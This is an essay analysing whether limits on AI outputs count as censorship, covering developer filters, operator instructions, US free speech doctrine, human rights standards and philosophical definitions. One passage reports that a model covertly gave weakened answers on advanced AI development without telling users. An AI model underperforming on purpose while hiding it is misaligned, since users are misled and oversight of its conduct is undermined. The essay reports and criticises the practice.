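# Which Restrictions on AI Outputs Count as Censorship

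## How AI outputs are restricted, and the free speech rules that may apply

The company that trains a large language model, called the developer, decides much of what the model will and will not write. Businesses that build products on the model add their own limits, and legislators in some countries do too. Users who run into these limits often call them censorship, while developers call them safety measures or product decisions. Which description fits depends on who imposed the limit and which legal rules bind that party.

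Four cases show how much the restrictions differ. A user in Australia asks Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, and the model declines, citing the Thai law that makes insulting the monarchy a crime. A virology student asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a coursework question, and an automated filter blocks it. An adult asks a chatbot for sexual fiction that is legal to write and read, and the model refuses because its developer's rules prohibit it. Someone uploads a photograph of a clothed person and asks for a "nudified" version, and the service blocks the request because the law requires it to.

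The flyer request comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The student's case follows from Anthropic's description of its filters. The other two cases are typical situations rather than recorded incidents.

### From training data to the user's account

Suppose the student asks how a particular virus gets into human cells. The earliest restriction on the answer comes from the developer's choice of training text. If the developer removes technical virology from that text, the student gets a thin or mistaken answer, with no sign that anyone restricted it. Some such gaps are unintentional. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese,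 the script of the mainland, but not when they wrote in Traditional Chinese. State censorship of Chinese text had apparently passed into the models through their training text.

After this first stage, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, so the developer trains it further. In this post-training, people compare sample answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It also learns when to refuse all or part of a request. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups opposing a proposed federal policy on AI accuracy, argue that post-training always requires value choices, so no neutral, unaltered model exists to go back to. The argument helps their case against the policy, but OpenAI, a leading developer, concedes a similar point in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that intelligence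 alone does not tell a model which trade-offs to make.

Developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), revised again in August 2026 according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, ranks instructions by authority. Businesses and users cannot override its hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. They can override its defaults, so a user who asks for an insulting comic roast should generally get one, despite the default against abuse. OpenAI adds that the models in service do not yet fully match the document. A refusal may therefore reflect a policy or a training error that the developer would want to fix, and the user sees the same polite wording in both cases.

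If the student is using a tutoring app, the model's answers may also be restricted by the operator, a business that builds a product on the developer's model. (OpenAI's documents call this business the "developer".) The operator places written instructions ahead of the user's message, and may confine the model to algebra. The constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service bot not to discuss current weather, presumably so that nobody takes its remarks as authoritative advice about delays. Claude should follow such an instruction even when the airline gives no reason. Because users usually cannot read these instructions, Claude should by default tell them what it cannot help with, whatever the operator wants and even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Developers write similar instructions for their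 own chatbots. Anthropic publishes its own, while other laboratories keep theirs private, as the legal and security publication Lawfare has noted.

The question may also go through a hazard filter, a classifier or rule separate from the main model that blocks requests or outputs judged to carry a risk of serious harm. The developer usually runs it, though cloud companies that host models offer filters too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules that separate permitted from blocked content, develop training examples from those rules, and train a smaller AI system on the examples. Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin, blocking some requests that are very likely harmless, because treating a disease can look much like spreading it. Developers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want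 to protect people against. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic loosened the filter in August but kept virology blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter also checks everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a lecture handout attached to an innocent question could trigger it.

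A conversation can continue after a block. In Anthropic's own apps, the system passes the student's question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The student sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses instead. In an app that another company has built on the model, that company decides whether to use a fallback model.

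An AI model can also give weaker help without disclosing it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building the most advanced AI systems, and did not tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible. The covert version is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, under which the model should either help as well as it can or make plain where it is not doing so.

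Other controls depend on who is asking. Developers reserve some models, or looser filters, for users they have vetted. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos class of models, which includes Fable 5, only to selected partners, and it now runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two tiers of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. A student without such credentials may get a fallback answer to a question that a verified researcher could get answered in full. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company is also building signals about an account's trustworthiness into its filters.

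A developer can also suspend or close a user's account. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* records that in November 2026 OpenAI added warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT as part of its work against child sexual abuse. A full ban is the bluntest control because it blocks every later request, including harmless ones.

### What the user can tell

Noels and colleagues classify the signs that might show a user that an output has been restricted. An error message in place of an answer probably comes from a filter outside the model, as does the same stock sentence given in reply to quite different questions. A refusal that the model words differently each time probably comes from post-training. These are assumptions about how companies build their systems, which outsiders cannot check directly.

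Silent omission is harder to detect. Noels and colleagues looked for it in 14 models' descriptions of well-known political figures. They counted an omission when one model left out something that most models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes. This method cannot detect omissions that nearly all models share.

Users also cannot rely on the reason a model gives. The Oversight Board found that some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the request concerned Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but then produced flyers against leaders such as Donald Trump and King Charles III. In the Thai case, the test set-up is better evidence of the cause than the model's explanation. The Board's researchers reached Gemini through a cloud service, switched off the service's additional content filters, and gave the model only a generic instruction to be helpful and do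 as the user asked. Operator instructions and outside filters are therefore unlikely causes, which leaves the training data and post-training. The Board could not determine which was responsible, or whether anyone had intended the result.

### The First Amendment's basic rules

In the United States, the First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to states and cities as well. It does not bind a private company acting on its own, because a violation requires what lawyers call state action. The Supreme Court restated this limit in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite. Courts can therefore test the statute behind the blocked photograph under the First Amendment. The amendment does not by itself restrict a developer's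 decision to refuse sexual fiction, and the developer may claim that it protects that decision as editorial judgment.

The First Amendment does not protect a few kinds of speech. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) lists bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation, false commercial advertising, copyright infringement, child pornography and, within constitutional limits, libel. Obscenity is also unprotected, as is incitement, which means urging people to break the law when they are likely to do so at once. Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from AI. If so, a legislature could probably require developers to keep such material out of their products, provided the law was specific enough for them to know what it covered.

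Falsehood as such is not an unprotected category of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court refused to let the government restrict speech merely to serve its interest in truth. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court protected "virtual" child pornography, made without any real child. Sunstein thinks that decision may deserve another look given current technology. Neither a textbook answer about how viruses enter cells nor sexual fiction that falls short of obscenity fits any of the unprotected categories.

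Whether the government may restrict protected speech depends largely on how it draws the rule. Sunstein imagines a law that forbids AI systems to make negative statements about the president but allows praise. That law is viewpoint-based because it depends on the opinion expressed, and courts almost never uphold such laws. A law that barred AI systems from discussing foreign policy at all would be content-based without favouring a side. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which requires the government to show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and the government usually fails. If the real aim of the foreign-policy ban was to silence critics of current policy, courts should treat it as viewpoint-based.

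Courts apply a more lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, to rules that do not depend on what anyone says, such as a ban on noisy parades at night. The government must show that the rule serves a significant interest, fits that interest reasonably closely, and leaves people other good ways to communicate. Sunstein expects a public university's ban on language models in examinations to pass this test, and a law limiting all use of AI to fifteen minutes each evening to fail it.

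Lawyers can disagree about whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral. Sunstein classes a ban on deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people) as content-neutral because it depends on how someone made the image, not on its message, though he grants that nobody can identify a deepfake without looking at its content. That reasoning fits a statute against nudified photographs less well, because the statute covers images based partly on what they show. The three advocacy groups make a similar argument against the proposed federal policy on accuracy. They say an accuracy standard is content-based on its face because an official cannot apply it without examining what the AI system wrote.

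### The right to receive information

A constitutional claim needs someone whose rights the government has infringed, and Sunstein sees no more reason to give such rights to today's AI than to a toaster. But the people who read its output do have rights, because the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights, because the law burdened the American reader. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that the state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films at home, even though the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It described "the right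 to receive information and ideas" as well established.

Sunstein puts the most weight on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who had no First Amendment rights as a foreigner seeking entry. The Court nonetheless recognised that the American professors who had invited him to speak had an interest in hearing him. Sunstein infers that a law against AI criticism of the president would violate the rights of the people who use AI, whatever the AI's own legal status. But the professors lost because the Court deferred to the government's special power over who may enter the country, which weakens the precedent. Sunstein himself lists as an open question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear or read something from AI, and he finds little development of the listener's right since the late 1980s.

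The right also restricts only the government. Lamont could insist that the Post Office deliver his mail, but he had no claim against a publisher that chose not to write to him. Similarly, the student has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic when a private filter blocks the question.

The user in Australia can appeal instead to human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The Oversight Board applies that standard to companies through the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which assign companies a responsibility to respect human rights. A user cannot sue under the Guiding Principles, but a critic can cite them to argue that a private developer's refusal wrongs someone. The First Amendment provides no basis for that argument.

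## What makes a restriction censorship

Whether the user who asked for the Thai protest flyer was censored depends on what "censorship" means, and people disagree about that. They roughly agree that a censor stops someone from expressing or obtaining some content, but that definition alone is too broad. The philosopher J.P. Messina points out in *Private Censorship* (2023) that a doctor who removes your tonsils stops you from speaking, and nobody calls the operation censorship. A friend who persuades you that your remark is a bad idea doesn't censor you either. A usable definition must also specify who does the stopping, or why, or with what justification. American constitutional law, human rights law and philosophy each add something different.

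### The constitutional definition

The narrowest definition of censorship is the suppression of speech by government, or by a private party whose act the law attributes to government. This is really a rule about who can violate the First Amendment, and lawyers can accept it without reserving the word "censorship" for governments. The law professor Timothy Zick, in *On "Censorship"*, is willing to use the word for private acts such as removing a speaker from a platform, but not for criticism or shaming, which are more speech.

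The Supreme Court applied the state action rule strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York State requires cable systems to carry channels for programmes the public submits, and the operator must air them first come, first served. A city may run the channel itself or name a private operator, and New York City named a nonprofit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film that accused the network of pleasing the city's elites rather than serving local residents. The network aired the film but later suspended both producers, saying that the film broke its rules against harassing or threatening staff and that Melendez had been in a physical altercation with its executive director. The producers said the network was punishing them for their views.

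The producers' suit could succeed only if the network was a state actor. Courts treat a private party as a state actor if the government compelled the action being challenged, is entwined with the party in carrying out its functions, or delegated a public function to it. That function must be one that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed. The producers relied on delegation and lost by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that running public-access channels did not qualify, because both private and public bodies had run them since the channels began. Very few functions pass the test, and the precedents mostly concern running elections or a company town. Opening private property to other people's speech does not make the owner a state actor either. If it did, owners would lose their editorial freedom whenever they let anyone else speak.

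A user whose chatbot refuses a request probably can't rely on delegation, because answering questions and drafting flyers have never been exclusively government functions. Compulsion fits the nudified photograph, because a statute requires the service to block it. Social media users have already tried and failed to bring private moderation under the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* (2022), later plaintiffs instead alleged that officials had coerced the platforms.

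The facts of *Halleck* show where this definition works badly. If the city had run the channel itself, it probably could not have suspended producers for their opinions. Instead it named a nonprofit to run the channel, one with no legal discretion over what to air, and the suspended producers lost their constitutional claim. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that governments could now escape their obligations in this way. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case argues that courts should confine the ruling to public access television, because governments now restrict online speech mainly through private intermediaries. Otherwise, a definition that looks only at who made the final decision will miss much of what governments do to restrict speech.

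### The human rights definition

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits a restriction on expression only if it passes three tests, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains. The first test, legality, requires a published law that is precise enough that people can know what it forbids and officials cannot apply it as they please. Second, the law must pursue a legitimate aim from a closed list: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Third, the restriction must be necessary, which means that it serves its aim, uses the least intrusive means that would work, and does no more damage to expression than the aim can justify.

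Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy is published, and its defenders can say that it protects a reputation or public order. But it fails the necessity test because the Committee treats heads of state as legitimate targets of criticism. A narrowly drafted law against nudified photographs would probably pass, because it protects the person in the picture. On this approach, a restriction can fairly be called censorship if it fails any of the tests; otherwise it is a lawful limit.

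The Covenant binds states, but the UN Human Rights Committee also reads it as requiring them to protect people against private acts that would impair free expression, so far as the right can apply between private parties. The First Amendment imposes no such duty. Even on the Committee's reading, individuals still depend on the state to pass a law or provide a remedy.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously, call on every business to avoid infringing human rights and to address any harm in which it is involved. This responsibility applies wherever the business operates, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. It is not a legal duty, because the principles create no new obligations in international law.

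The Oversight Board has applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to AI developers. Under Principle 23, a company facing a conflict between local law and human rights should look for ways to honour the rights. Principle 19 covers harms linked to a company through its business relationships. From this the Board infers that a developer should help businesses building on its model understand when government pressure has influenced an answer. In the Board's view, a model that applies one country's illegitimate speech law to users elsewhere could amount to "censorship-by-proxy" even if nobody intended it.

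These tests work poorly when applied literally to companies. Suppose an operator tells an AI algebra tutor to discuss nothing but algebra, and it declines a question about the King of Thailand. No law prescribed the restriction, and keeping children on task is not among the aims that Article 19 lists, so the restriction fails the tests even though the pupil has lost almost nothing. The drafters wrote the tests for states, which must justify every restriction they impose. A business that offers one limited product among many does not owe its users the same justification, and it has expressive interests of its own. Applying the tests sensibly to companies therefore requires first asking whether the restriction seriously impairs anyone's ability to speak or find things out.

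### The philosophical definition

Philosophers who write about private censorship tend to want "censorship" to describe an act without condemning it. This is because, as Dwyer explains in *Censorship*, someone who defines censorship as always wrong merely asserts what the would-be censor denies, without giving a reason to reject the restriction.

*The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'* (Cohen and Cohen) gives the broadest neutral definition, in which one agent censors another by intentionally suppressing, denying or withholding some liberty to express themselves or communicate. Under this definition, a journal editor who rejects a manuscript censors its author, and parents who make their children be quiet at bedtime censor them. Most such acts are harmless. The definition excludes accidental silencing, such as bumping into a stranger in mid-conversation and knocking them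 over.

Messina thinks that a definition this wide makes it hard to see why anyone would care about censorship, and proposes a narrower one based on the censor's reasons. On this definition, censorship is the attempt to suppress expressive content because the censor considers it dangerous, a threat to moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or bad for the censor's own material interests. An editor who turns down an article for lack of space is therefore not a censor. CBS was a censor when it cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from its drama *The Good Fight* to avoid offending people who mattered to its business. The German students who burned books in 1933 were also censors, even apart from the Nazi state's own censorship. Unlike Cohen and Cohen, Messina also counts attempts that fail.

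Under Messina's definition, a private party can censor without holding any particular amount of power over what others can say. Power matters when judging whether the censorship was wrong and what anyone should do about it. To separate whether an act is censorship from whether it is wrong, Messina varies the CBS case so that executives cut a scene that shows viewers how to build a bomb from household goods. The executives are censors, but they act rightly because they correctly believe that showing the scene would almost certainly lead to violence. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's virology filter is censorship because the company blocks the content as dangerous. It is harder to say whether the filter is justified than in the bomb case, since Anthropic knows it also blocks many harmless questions.

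Some readers find even this definition too broad. *Does it take a government to censor?*, a review in the Washington Examiner, accepts that an editor in chief who drops a commissioned political essay for fear of cancelled subscriptions looks like a censor, but objects that the clause about material interests also covers decisions that nobody worries about. The airline that keeps its customer-service bot from discussing the weather is probably an example, if it does so to avoid costly misunderstandings.

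The Thai flyer poses a different problem for Messina's definition and for Cohen and Cohen's, because both require that someone meant to suppress something. If the refusal was an unintended result of training, nobody tried to suppress criticism of the king, so under them it is not censorship, however closely it matches what a Thai censor would want. The answer might change if the developer learned of the pattern and chose to leave it in place.

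The definitions sort the four cases from the beginning in different ways.

| Restriction | First Amendment | Human rights standards | Messina's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer against the King of Thailand | No known state action | Hard to justify, because the flyer is political criticism | Only if someone meant to suppress the criticism |
| Virology coursework | No known state action | Legitimate aim; blocking coursework may be disproportionate | Censorship, possibly justified |
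| Lawful sexual fiction | No known state action | Unclear, because the tests do not list a company's own editorial aims | Censorship, if the developer's reasons are moral or commercial |
| Nudified photograph | State action through the statute, which a court can review | Probably justified by the rights of the person shown | Probably censorship, and easy to justify |

### The word as a verdict

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer offers an explanation of why such disagreements persist. Robert Post, who summarises the argument in the introduction to *Censorship and Silencing*, starts from public institutions that have to choose. A public library buys some books and not others, a school sets a curriculum, and an arts agency funds a fraction of its applicants. If every exclusion were censorship, a library would be censoring whenever it chose which books to buy. In practice, people call only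 some of these choices censorship. Schauer concludes that they apply the label after deciding who should have authority over the content. For example, someone who thinks artists should decide which art receives public money will call a decency rule censorship, while someone who would leave the decision to elected politicians probably will not.

Schauer's account fits many arguments about AI. A critic and a defender of the virology filter can agree on how it works, what it blocks and why Anthropic built it. They may still disagree about whether a private company should decide which biology questions a student can ask, and whoever calls the filter "censorship" or "safety" takes a position on that. The weakness of Schauer's account is that it does not settle who should decide. Post acknowledges that applying the judgement is deeply perplexing wherever the state restricts speech by means other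 than direct civil or criminal penalties.

Machine-learning researchers often use the word "censorship" without judging whether a restriction is justified. Noels and colleagues, for example, call refusals, error messages and stock denials "hard censorship", and call omissions and played-down facts "soft censorship". Makers of modified open models similarly advertise them as "uncensored", meaning that the models seldom refuse. This usage is practical because researchers outside a company can count refusals but usually can't see the reasons for them.

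A count of refusals combines cases with very different causes. The same sentence can be missing from a model's output because a Chinese developer obeyed a regulation, an American developer wanted to avoid bad publicity, or the training text had a gap. The remedy for the first is repealing a law, for the second changing a company's policy, and for the third finding better data. Readers cannot tell from a high "censorship rate" which of these would help, and calling the result censorship implies that someone is to blame, which the researchers may not have investigated.

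Post makes a related complaint about humanities scholars who, influenced by Michel Foucault, found censorship in every convention that shapes speech. Their approach gave them no way to distinguish James Joyce's struggle to publish *Ulysses* from a poor client's difficulty in being heard by a lawyer. Tests of AI outputs measure what is better called "refusal" or "omission," and calling either one censorship requires further evidence.

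### Six questions about a restriction

That evidence concerns six factors on which the definitions depend. The constitutional definition depends on who imposed the restriction. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a man accused of using it to harass his former girlfriend. Five days later a California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until May 6, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man was locked out both before and after the order, but only the order was an act of government.

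A company can make a decision itself and still have little real choice, so it matters what threat it faced. Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, a historian's essay, describes "middleman censorship", in which pressure leads one party to suppress another's work, as when a publisher withdraws a controversial title. The publisher might fear a lawsuit, an official or a boycott. The official's threat comes from government, and so does the threat of a lawsuit when a statute creates the liability. A boycott is usually an exercise of other people's freedom.

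Whether a restriction is censorship depends partly on whether it is based on viewpoint, subject or hazard. Messina's classroom examples show the difference between the first two. A biology professor who cuts short a student's speech about the military-industrial complex is keeping to the subject, but a teacher who bars controversial political opinions from a discussion to which they are relevant is censoring. A hazard rule differs from both because it targets what people could do with the information, such as growing a pathogen, rather than what they might come to believe. Developers and governments can misstate their grounds, so a stated hazard needs checking against what the rule actually blocks. A restriction may also involve no objection to the content. An author interviewed by UChicago News describes how inherited copyright rules can keep an e-book from Australian readers as effectively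 as a ban.

The timing of a restriction and the review that follows it also matter. The United States jailed the socialist Charles Schenck during the First World War for a pamphlet urging men to resist the draft, but he had already distributed it, so people could read it and judge his conviction for themselves. When a model refuses to write a flyer, there is nothing to read. Nearly all restrictions on AI outputs work in advance like this, so timing alone does little to tell them apart, and review is a more useful distinction. A court order comes with a judge, reasons and a date for the next hearing, while a filter can block a question instantly without hearing from the person who asked it.

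The harm depends on whose speech or access is lost and what alternatives remain. Cohen and Cohen measure the extent of censorship by how many people it affects, how effective it is, how many settings it covers and how long it lasts. They also argue that a speaker excluded from a platform can usually turn to a substitute, such as a billboard, a letter to a newspaper or a conversation in the park, even if it costs more or works less well. Messina likewise notes that leaving a platform is much easier than leaving a country, though less so when one firm dominates. Users of AI models may have fewer alternatives than the number of products suggests. The Oversight Board points out that a restriction in one underlying model may affect every product built on it, so a user who switches apps may meet the same refusal.

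The last consideration is whether the user knows about the restriction. Messina compares two imaginary social networks. Rightbook openly limits itself to conservative opinion, and Messina would leave it free to do so. Partisanbook claims to be open to everyone but quietly removes whatever falls outside the Republican platform, which deceives its members even if it violates no right to free speech. The same objection could be made to the covert weakening of Claude Fable 5's answers. Notifying users is also practical. In 2024, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because of a government request. Such a notice does not make the removal right, but users learn from it whom to complain to and that they may need to look elsewhere.

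## Whether an AI system is a speaker, an intermediary or a tool

The law on speech intermediaries, which carry, host, sell or find other people's speech, assumes three roles. When a shop sells a novel, the novelist is the speaker, the shop is the intermediary and the customer is the listener. When a model writes a short story on request, there is still a reader, but it is hard to say who the speaker is. The user typed a sentence of instructions, the developer trained the model, and many writers produced the text it learned from, but none of them composed the story or read it before it appeared.

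Who fills that role affects who can object when a government restricts the story. An author can complain of being silenced and a reader of losing access, but the maker of a faulty heater has no free speech complaint.

### Bookseller, search engine, ghostwriter, librarian

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made a bookseller liable for stocking an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. Under such a rule he would have sold only books he had inspected, and his customers would have lost access to lawful ones. A developer is in a similar position because it cannot read every answer before the user does. But a model's answer, unlike a book in a shop, has no separate author. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability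 for material that others provide, does not cover AI output because the program composes the text itself.

A search engine is closer to a model that looks things up on the web. The law professor Peter Salib recounts in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that scholars were arguing about search engines before chatbots existed. Stuart Minor Benjamin held that search results are the company's speech because the ranking formula contains its judgment about which pages are worth reading. Tim Wu replied that the company mostly wants the engine to organise the internet, not to say anything. A model goes further than either of them had in mind because it replaces the pages with its own wording. Refusing to write an answer also differs from hiding a page in search results, because the hidden page still exists at its address while the answer does not exist anywhere.

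A ghostwriter is the better comparison for the Thai protest flyer, because the user intends to adopt the words and hand them out as a personal statement, as a politician does with a speech someone else drafted. The virology student instead wants an explanation from a source that knows more, which is what a reference librarian provides. That comparison is imperfect, because librarians have free speech rights of their own and library visitors can usually check the shelves themselves.

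One model can do all of this work, so whether it is best compared to a speaker, an intermediary or a tool depends on what the user is doing with the output. A court that applies one comparison to every use will get some cases wrong.

### Moody v. NetChoice and what it left open

Developers who claim a speaker's rights rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and the Florida law gave special protection to political candidates and news organisations. Trade associations for the platforms sued, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results.

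The Supreme Court set both decisions aside without ruling on whether either law was valid. The associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole instead of its application to particular facts. A court hearing such a challenge must determine everything the law covers and weigh its unconstitutional applications against the rest. The lower courts had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's and had hardly considered whether the laws also covered direct messages or online marketplaces.

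Justice Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to a curated feed. A party that compiles other people's speech is itself engaging in expression when it decides what to include, what to exclude and how to arrange the result. The Court had already protected this editorial judgment for newspapers and parade organisers. A platform keeps this protection even if it accepts most of what people submit, and a state may not override its choices to produce what the state considers a better balance of opinion. Barthold (2026), who argues for protecting AI outputs in *AI + 1A*, concedes that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the result, though a majority joined it to guide the lower courts.

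The feeds before the Court applied written content standards. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and give them whatever they seem to want. Justice Barrett joined the majority but also wrote separately. She thought the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts on some subject, even if they build an algorithm to find the posts and it does most of the deleting. But she questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what is hateful. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, raised a similar question about decisions that even an algorithm's designers cannot explain, but none of the four justices answered either question.

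Barrett's two examples help to sort restrictions on AI outputs. Anthropic's virology filter resembles the first because staff write rules about what to block and train the filter on them. A general instruction to refuse harmful requests resembles the second because the model must work out what counts as harm. The refusal to write the Thai flyer may not have been anyone's choice, and if it was an accident of training, the developer would struggle to defend it as editorial judgment.

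Lower courts are still working out the consequences. In June, Masnick (2026) reported in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that Judge Robert Hinkle had refused both sides' requests to decide the returned Florida case without a trial, but had again treated moderation as protected. In August a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered such a feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. States could try the "mirror" argument on chatbots, whose answers also follow what the user asks for,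 but it would be weaker against a developer's rules about what to refuse.

### Developers and their design choices

Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Moody* to argue that the developer is the speaker. Barthold argues that selecting and shaping material into a larger work is expressive, and that developers do this when they choose training text, set the goals of training and decide what the model should decline. Nobody has to choose each item for the whole to be protected, Barthold adds, citing *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The parade was the organisers' own expression even though they had admitted almost everyone else without editing their messages. By the same reasoning, a model's outputs are the developer's expression even though no employee chose the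 sentences.

Barthold also points to public reactions. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People criticised Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. The episode proves that Google controlled the output, but not that the output was Google's expression, since people also blame companies for faults in products that express nothing, such as a car's brakes.

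Salib objects that a speaker must have something to say. The designer of a political video game tries to keep it on message, and a game that satirises a dictatorship would fail if it started praising the regime. Developers of language models instead want a system that can produce almost any statement. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has a view on the subject. Training a model to be polite and careful does not make its answers the company's messages either. Salib compares this to a mother who teaches her child to be kind. If the child says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said so, and she may not even like Jennifer.

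Barthold replies that a library is protected even though no one knows every opinion on its shelves, and that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. Volokh compares the developer to a newspaper publisher, who influences coverage by hiring reporters and setting procedures without writing the articles. The publisher comparison is the best of the three because developers do encourage some kinds of content and inhibit others, but it does not show that OpenAI was telling anyone about rootworms.

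The two sides disagree less about refusals. Salib accepts that shaping a model may be expressive, even if the outputs are not the developer's speech. A company that decides its model will not write sexual fiction has made a specific choice about what to produce, which people can understand and criticise. The developer therefore has a stronger claim to be a speaker when it excludes content than it has for most of what the model writes.

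Developers who claim AI output as their own speech will also find it harder to disown false statements in it. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit over false statements its AI made about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Volokh, who favours broad protection, thinks defamation law should apply to chatbots much as it does to newspapers. In his view, a company that advertises its model's bar exam scores cannot tell a libel court that no one should believe the model's output.

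### Users as readers and writers

Volokh considers the user's rights a firmer basis for protection than the developer's. He argues that if free speech exists so that citizens can govern themselves and search for the truth, the First Amendment has to protect listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. A law against reading Machiavelli would violate the rights of living readers even though dead authors have no constitutional rights. Volokh concludes that a state could not bar AI systems from discussing abortion or climate change, because users would lose arguments that might persuade them.

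His other argument is that AI helps its users speak, as a camera does. Federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record police officers in public because a recording can become part of what someone later says, even though the camera is not a speaker and the person filming may say nothing at the time. A model helps in the same way when it drafts a flyer or finds facts for an article. Sunstein likewise reasons that a ban on producing certain material with AI regulates the person who writes the prompt.

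The main difficulty is how much protection a listener gets. Salib agrees that users have a constitutional interest in AI outputs, but he places listening, along with the tools people use to speak, in an outer zone of the First Amendment, where regulation burdens speech only indirectly and courts apply more forgiving tests. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* supports him to some extent, because the listeners lost. Barthold thinks the case favors neither side, and he admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as an extension of someone else's right to speak.

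Volokh argues instead that the ordinary rules, including strict scrutiny, should apply to AI output. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* supports his view, because the Court decided it entirely on the basis of the reader's rights. Drawing on *Smith*, Barthold adds that if listeners had a right only to what survived regulation at the source, a government could empty a bookshop without violating its customers' rights. But the magazine in *Lamont* already existed and only needed to be delivered. A user who claims a right to an AI system's answer is asking courts to extend that precedent to the creation of new text.

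Salib also disputes that users speak through the model. People ask a chatbot for a joke or an answer because they do not already have one, so the reply is no more their speech than a friend's reply would be. This argument is convincing for the virology student but much less so for the flyer. Someone who specifies the message, corrects the draft and prints it under their own name has adopted the words, and a law that blocked the draft would interfere with that person's political speech.

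### The argument that nobody with rights is speaking

Salib concludes from these objections that AI outputs are not protected speech. He argues that protected speech must be a communication from someone with First Amendment rights, that AI systems have no such rights, and that neither developers nor users convey their own thoughts through the outputs. In his view, the speech rights of corporations do not change this conclusion, because they derive from the rights of the people who make up the corporation.

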